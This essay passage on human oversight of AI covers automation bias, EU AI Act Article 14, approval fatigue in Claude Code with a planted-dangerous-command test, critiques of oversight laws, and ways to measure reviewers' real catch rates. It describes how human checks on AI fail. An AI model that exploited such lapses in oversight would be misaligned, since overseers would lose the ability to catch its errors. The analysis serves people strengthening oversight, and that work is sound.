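The clinic should then test the 20-second rule on doctors whose data it didn't use to choose the rule, and test it again whenever the scribe changes. It should also keep the threshold secret, since a doctor who knows it can wait until it has passed.

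## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

Human oversight adds something only if the overseer forms their own judgment. If they stop, somebody has to notice, and often only the overseer can. The clinic that planted errors in draft notes didn't have to rely on its doctors to notice, but many laws and workplaces do rely on the overseer.

### Where oversight depends on self-knowledge

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically, which the law calls automation bias.

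These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

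*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats the Act's mention of automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But knowing about a tendency is different from noticing it in yourself. A driver can know that people get drowsy on motorways and still not notice their own attention slipping. Similarly, an overseer could read all the guidance on automation bias, stop checking a month later, and believe they were still checking.

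For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

People also rely on human judgment where no law requires it. Coding agents ask users to approve commands before running them, and software teams have a developer review each change before it goes into the product. AI companies ask people which of two answers is better and train models on the replies, treating each reply as the rater's own preference. But most people in Wu's experiment didn't object when the answer they had rejected was presented as their choice. A rater's lapse affects more than one answer, because the model learns from it.

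### Clicking "approve"

The best published data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until recently, it asked most users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts asking permission to run a command. That figure doesn't measure how carefully they read the prompts, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful user would approve 97% too. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but they may reject a plan because they want something different, and a routine command gives them little to disagree about.

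Anthropic also ran a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had less to lose than ordinary users, since they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's attention faded. Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest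 in showing that people review prompts badly. Even so, a catch rate several times higher would have been poor for commands meant to look dangerous.

Anthropic doesn't report asking the testers whether they had been reading the commands, so the experiment shows a failure to check, but not whether the testers were aware of it. Some users certainly know they aren't checking, because they have switched the prompts off. About 25% of interactive sessions start with them off. Those users can take precautions, such as keeping backups, but someone who clicks "approve" 80 times without reading may feel in control and take none.

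Users can oversee an agent by approving every step, or by letting it run and interrupting when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News adds that the share exceeded 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

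Experienced users' more frequent interruptions could mean that they watch the agent's work and step in when it matters. But users who have turned off approvals have fewer other ways to stop the agent, so we would expect them to interrupt more even if they paid no more attention than before. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. To find out whether experienced users oversee the agent well, researchers would need to know how many of its mistakes those users stopped.

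### Can an oversight rule do harm?

A rule that requires human checking may be worse than no rule if people can't do the checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument, based on a survey of 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement.

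Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. A decision no longer counts as "solely" automated if an official approves it, even if that official approves everything unread. Officials who use their discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the US, for example, judges frequently overrode a program's recommendation to release defendants before trial, which pushed up detention rates. Automation bias also undermines meaningful review, because it persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

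According to Green, oversight rules that don't work make a faulty system look safe to adopt and shift the blame for its mistakes from the people who chose it to the person who used it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

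Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges use COMPAS scores to inform a sentence but not to determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them.

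The ruling also assumes that a judge can tell what they would have decided without the score. Green cites evidence that judges and others often defer to such advice, or weigh a case differently because of it, without realising it. In simulated cases, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else. A judge influenced in this way could sincerely tell an appeal court that the score made no difference.

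Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful. They point to cases where people did catch automated systems' errors, and argue that oversight works if the overseer meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and respond to it.
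- **Self-control:** they can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

This helps to explain why some arrangements fail. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. That person has a stop button and good intentions but lacks self-control in this sense. If offloading goes unnoticed, they may not know they lack it. An overseer could meet all four conditions in the first week, meet only three by the tenth, and report no change.

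Another reply is that no single overseer has to catch everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct one patient's report while a developer looks for trends across thousands of reports and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

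Layers of oversight help only if they rely on separate evidence. Suppose a developer measures an AI's accuracy by how often radiologists correct it. If the radiologists stop reading carefully, they make fewer corrections, and the AI appears to improve.

Green's argument is strongest where people have nothing to check the AI's output against, such as when a judge is given a prediction of whether a defendant will be arrested again. A lawyer reading an AI summary of a contract can open the contract. Green's evidence also predates ChatGPT and mostly concerns predictions rather than text, so it doesn't show that nobody can check AI summaries. Still, being able to check isn't enough, since the doctors sent faulty drafts unedited.

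Green doesn't propose removing the human either, but would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it for important decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then review its case. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which couldn't rely on the overseer's self-confidence as evidence. Private companies could use the same test.

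### Forty missed errors or 130

A false belief about checking does less damage when there are fewer errors to miss. Suppose the reviewers at a law firm handle 10,000 AI summaries a year, 200 of which contain an error. They believe that they catch 80% of the errors, but they really catch 35%. The number that get through is

errors × (1 − catch rate).

| | 200 errors | 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of 80%, as they believe | 40 | 4 |
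| Catch rate of 35%, the true figure | 130 | 13 |
| No checking at all | 200 | 20 |

The reviewers think that 40 errors get through, but the real number is 130. If the firm switches to a model that makes a tenth as many errors, only 13 get through, even though the reviewers overestimate their checking as much as before. Their catch rate might fall, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But even if they stopped checking altogether, only 20 errors would get through, half as many as they thought they were missing before the switch.

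For a lot of office work, a better model helps more than a more careful reviewer. With the old model, raising the catch rate to the hypothetical 80% would still leave 40 errors. This is a good argument against putting a lot of resources into vigilance when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct.

But it assumes that the firm keeps doing the same amount of work. If the firm trusts the better model with ten times as many summaries, there are 200 errors again, and 130 get through.

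An error count also doesn't reflect how much each error costs. Suppose 10 of the original 200 errors cost $100,000 each and the other 190 cost $100 each. The better model removes 180 of the $100 errors and none of the $100,000 ones. If reviewers catch 35% of both kinds, the firm's expected loss falls only from about $662,000 to $651,000, even though the number of errors falls by 90%. Because the reviewers believe they catch 80%, the firm expects to lose about $200,000 and may buy too little insurance.

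Errors can also affect many users at once. If 1,000 law firms use the same model and it misreads a new type of clause, they could all receive the same wrong summary in the same month. This could put the same bad term into contracts across an industry before anyone discovers the error, whereas 1,000 unrelated mistakes spread over several years might be manageable.

One advantage of a shared error is that only one reviewer has to spot it and warn the others. If each of 1,000 firms independently had a 1% chance of catching it, the probability that all of them would miss it would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But the chances aren't independent if the summary looks right to everyone. A reviewer who does spot the error may also correct only their own copy, without warning the others.

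The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches has a similar weakness. Two people who each independently caught 80% of false matches would together miss 4%. If each caught 35%, they would together miss 42%, or 65% if they always missed the same ones.

### Twice the code, no more reverts

At least one company has greatly increased its use of AI without an obvious fall in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that were later undone did not rise.

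This is evidence against the claim that people check AI's work badly. If the AI had written worse code and the reviewers had approved it, the share of reverted changes should have gone up. This evidence also comes from ordinary work over time, unlike most of the evidence for that claim.

But reverts capture only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Developers often fix a fault with another change instead, which leaves no revert. A security hole can sit in the code for years before anyone finds it. And if the number of changes doubles while the share reverted stays the same, the number of reverted changes also about doubles, and each may have caused trouble before someone removed it.

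Reviewers can check less carefully without any rise in the share of faulty changes that get through. Suppose 5% of software changes used to contain a fault and reviewers caught 80% of the faults, so 1% of changes went in faulty. If AI reduces the faulty share to 2% and reviewers now catch only half, 1% of changes still go in faulty. The firm's software is no worse, and its managers may reasonably be satisfied, but they would be wrong to expect reviewers to catch 80% of the faults if a later model turned out to be less reliable.

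### Getting people to think again

Several designs try to keep people's judgment active while they use AI. The fractions experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* compared two of them in August 2026. One was a short message after each problem that described how people had used the assistant, explained what that use meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It didn't tell them to ask for less help.

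On average across the groups, the messages cut requests for the full answer from about 17% of problems to 12%, and raised unaided test scores from 60% to 66%. The increase in test scores is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change in odds ran from a 2% fall to a 133% rise.

The messages seem to have interrupted a habit. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too about 70% of the time without the messages and 56% with them.

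The other design gave people 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. This made people use the assistant less overall, but it didn't significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. The points had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might have had a larger effect.

The messages didn't make people better at judging themselves, which is the most interesting result for unnoticed offloading. They predicted their test scores no more accurately, and their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were right. They behaved differently because the program told them what they had been doing. They might go back to their old habits if the messages stopped, but the experiment didn't test this. They also did only about as well as the people who had practised without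 AI.

A similar message could work for oversight. The insurance clerk who believes that she checks half of her files could get a message every Friday showing how many she had opened that week. If it showed 5 out of 50, she could see that she was checking far fewer than she thought, even without better insight into her own attention.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking people to think before the AI wrote anything. In the study, 297 workers wrote two professional briefs with an AI, including a proposal on a four-day week for city employees. For the first brief, about half of the workers had to specify the reader, the message and the aim, then choose how to break the task down. Everyone wrote the second brief without this scaffold.

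| | With the scaffold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Later recalled the first topic | 65% | 46% |
| Later recalled the second topic | 54% | 38% |

An AI model scored the scaffold group's first briefs 0.09 points higher than the other group's on a four-point scale, and their second briefs, written without the scaffold, 0.07 points higher. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, put the advantage at about 0.4 points on both. The two groups took almost the same time on the second brief, so a single practice session might be worth the extra 11 minutes.

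The recall figures are less convincing. Kewenig and colleagues hadn't preregistered the study, and only 159 people returned for the recall test three days later. The researchers gave credit to anyone who could name either of the two topics, but someone can remember writing about a four-day week without having judged the arguments for it.

The workers who used the scaffold rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control, even though their briefs were better. A company that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred would probably reject the scaffold. On the second brief, 37% of the workers who had used the scaffold and 44% of the others pasted in much of the task's wording as a prompt.

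Neither experiment included planted errors, so we don't know whether either design would help people catch an AI's mistakes. Ren's reflection prompts appeared to reduce acceptance of wrong advice, but the inconsistencies in that study make it a weak basis for a policy.

### What to measure, and how often

An organisation that relies on people to check AI should measure how many errors they catch, how often they flag correct output, and how many errors they think they catch. It should do this before counting the human check as a safeguard, as Green recommends for governments.

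With 10,000 summaries a year, the law firm could plant an error in 1% of them and remove any the reviewers miss before the summaries reach a client. If the reviewers caught 35 of the 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate would be 35%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A quarterly estimate based on 25 planted errors would have a margin of about 19 points, which is too imprecise to detect a small decline but precise enough to show that the true rate isn't 80%.

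Measuring the catch rate once a year, with a rough check each quarter, is probably enough while the work stays the same. The firm should also measure again when it changes the model, gives reviewers more to do, or starts using summaries for more serious cases. Any of these could change how people check, and a catch rate measured with an older model may not apply to the new one's mistakes.

Reviewers' override rate is a poor target. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 10,000 outputs and a manager tells reviewers to override 5% of the outputs. They would have to override 500, at least 480 of which were correct.

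If staff may have to work without AI, the organisation should test that too. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes regular "AI-off" assessments and a measure of drift:

(later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests.

If a team's average falls from 15 out of 20 to 13 in six months, its drift is −2 ÷ 6, a loss of a third of a case per month. A two-point fall for one person could easily be luck, but the same average fall across 50 people would be much harder to attribute to chance. As in other withdrawal tests, the cases must be equally difficult each time, and the team needs a comparison group without AI. Like the paper's dependency ratio, the measure has been tested only in simulation. Testing twice a year would be a reasonable start, since the Polish study of colonoscopies compared periods of only three months.

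### Measurement without surveillance

Managers could also use the records needed for this measurement to see which employees open the fewest files. That would make work unpleasant and spoil the measurement. Reviewers who fear for their jobs can open every file without reading it, flag far too much, or spend their time hunting for planted errors. They also have a strong incentive to overstate how much they check.

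A private self-check such as Alam's PAUSE avoids this. It is designed to run in a person's web browser without a login, and it calculates the results there without storing or sending them. Employers therefore can't use the results to discipline anyone, but they can't learn anything from them either. Most of the questions also ask people to report their own behaviour, and Alam stresses that PAUSE isn't a validated test.

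Alam describes another approach, the Offloading Score by Padmakumar and colleagues, which estimates how much effort a person handed over to AI by reconstructing how they would have worked without it. Its developers validated it with 40 programmers. The score could reveal offloading that self-reports miss, but it requires a detailed log of the person's work.

An organisation can learn most of what it needs to know about unnoticed offloading without anyone having to see individual results. Each person's belief has to be compared with their own behaviour, but software can do this. It could match a reviewer's estimate of their catch rate with their actual rate under a random code, add the difference to the team's average, and then delete both figures. The manager would learn, for example, that the team's catch rate is 45 points lower than the team thinks. Reviewers could see their own figures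 if they wanted to.

Reporting only team averages protects individuals only if the team is fairly large. In a team of two, either reviewer could work out the other's result from the average and their own. The organisation should therefore set a minimum group size, perhaps ten, and combine smaller teams. It should also collect only the data it will use. If planted errors give a good estimate of the catch rate, the organisation does not need to track anyone's eyes or keystrokes.

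Before testing starts, staff should know that it will happen, who will see the results, and when the software will delete the records. Once the tests start, they have to continue permanently, as they do at airports.

Some jobs justify recording each person's results. Airports record each baggage screener's catch rate because a single missed bomb could kill hundreds of people, and a hospital might reasonably do the same for staff who approve dangerous drugs. If someone scores low, their employer should examine their workload as well as their performance. Retraining would not give more time to a pharmacist who has to approve 90 prescriptions an hour, or one every 40 seconds.
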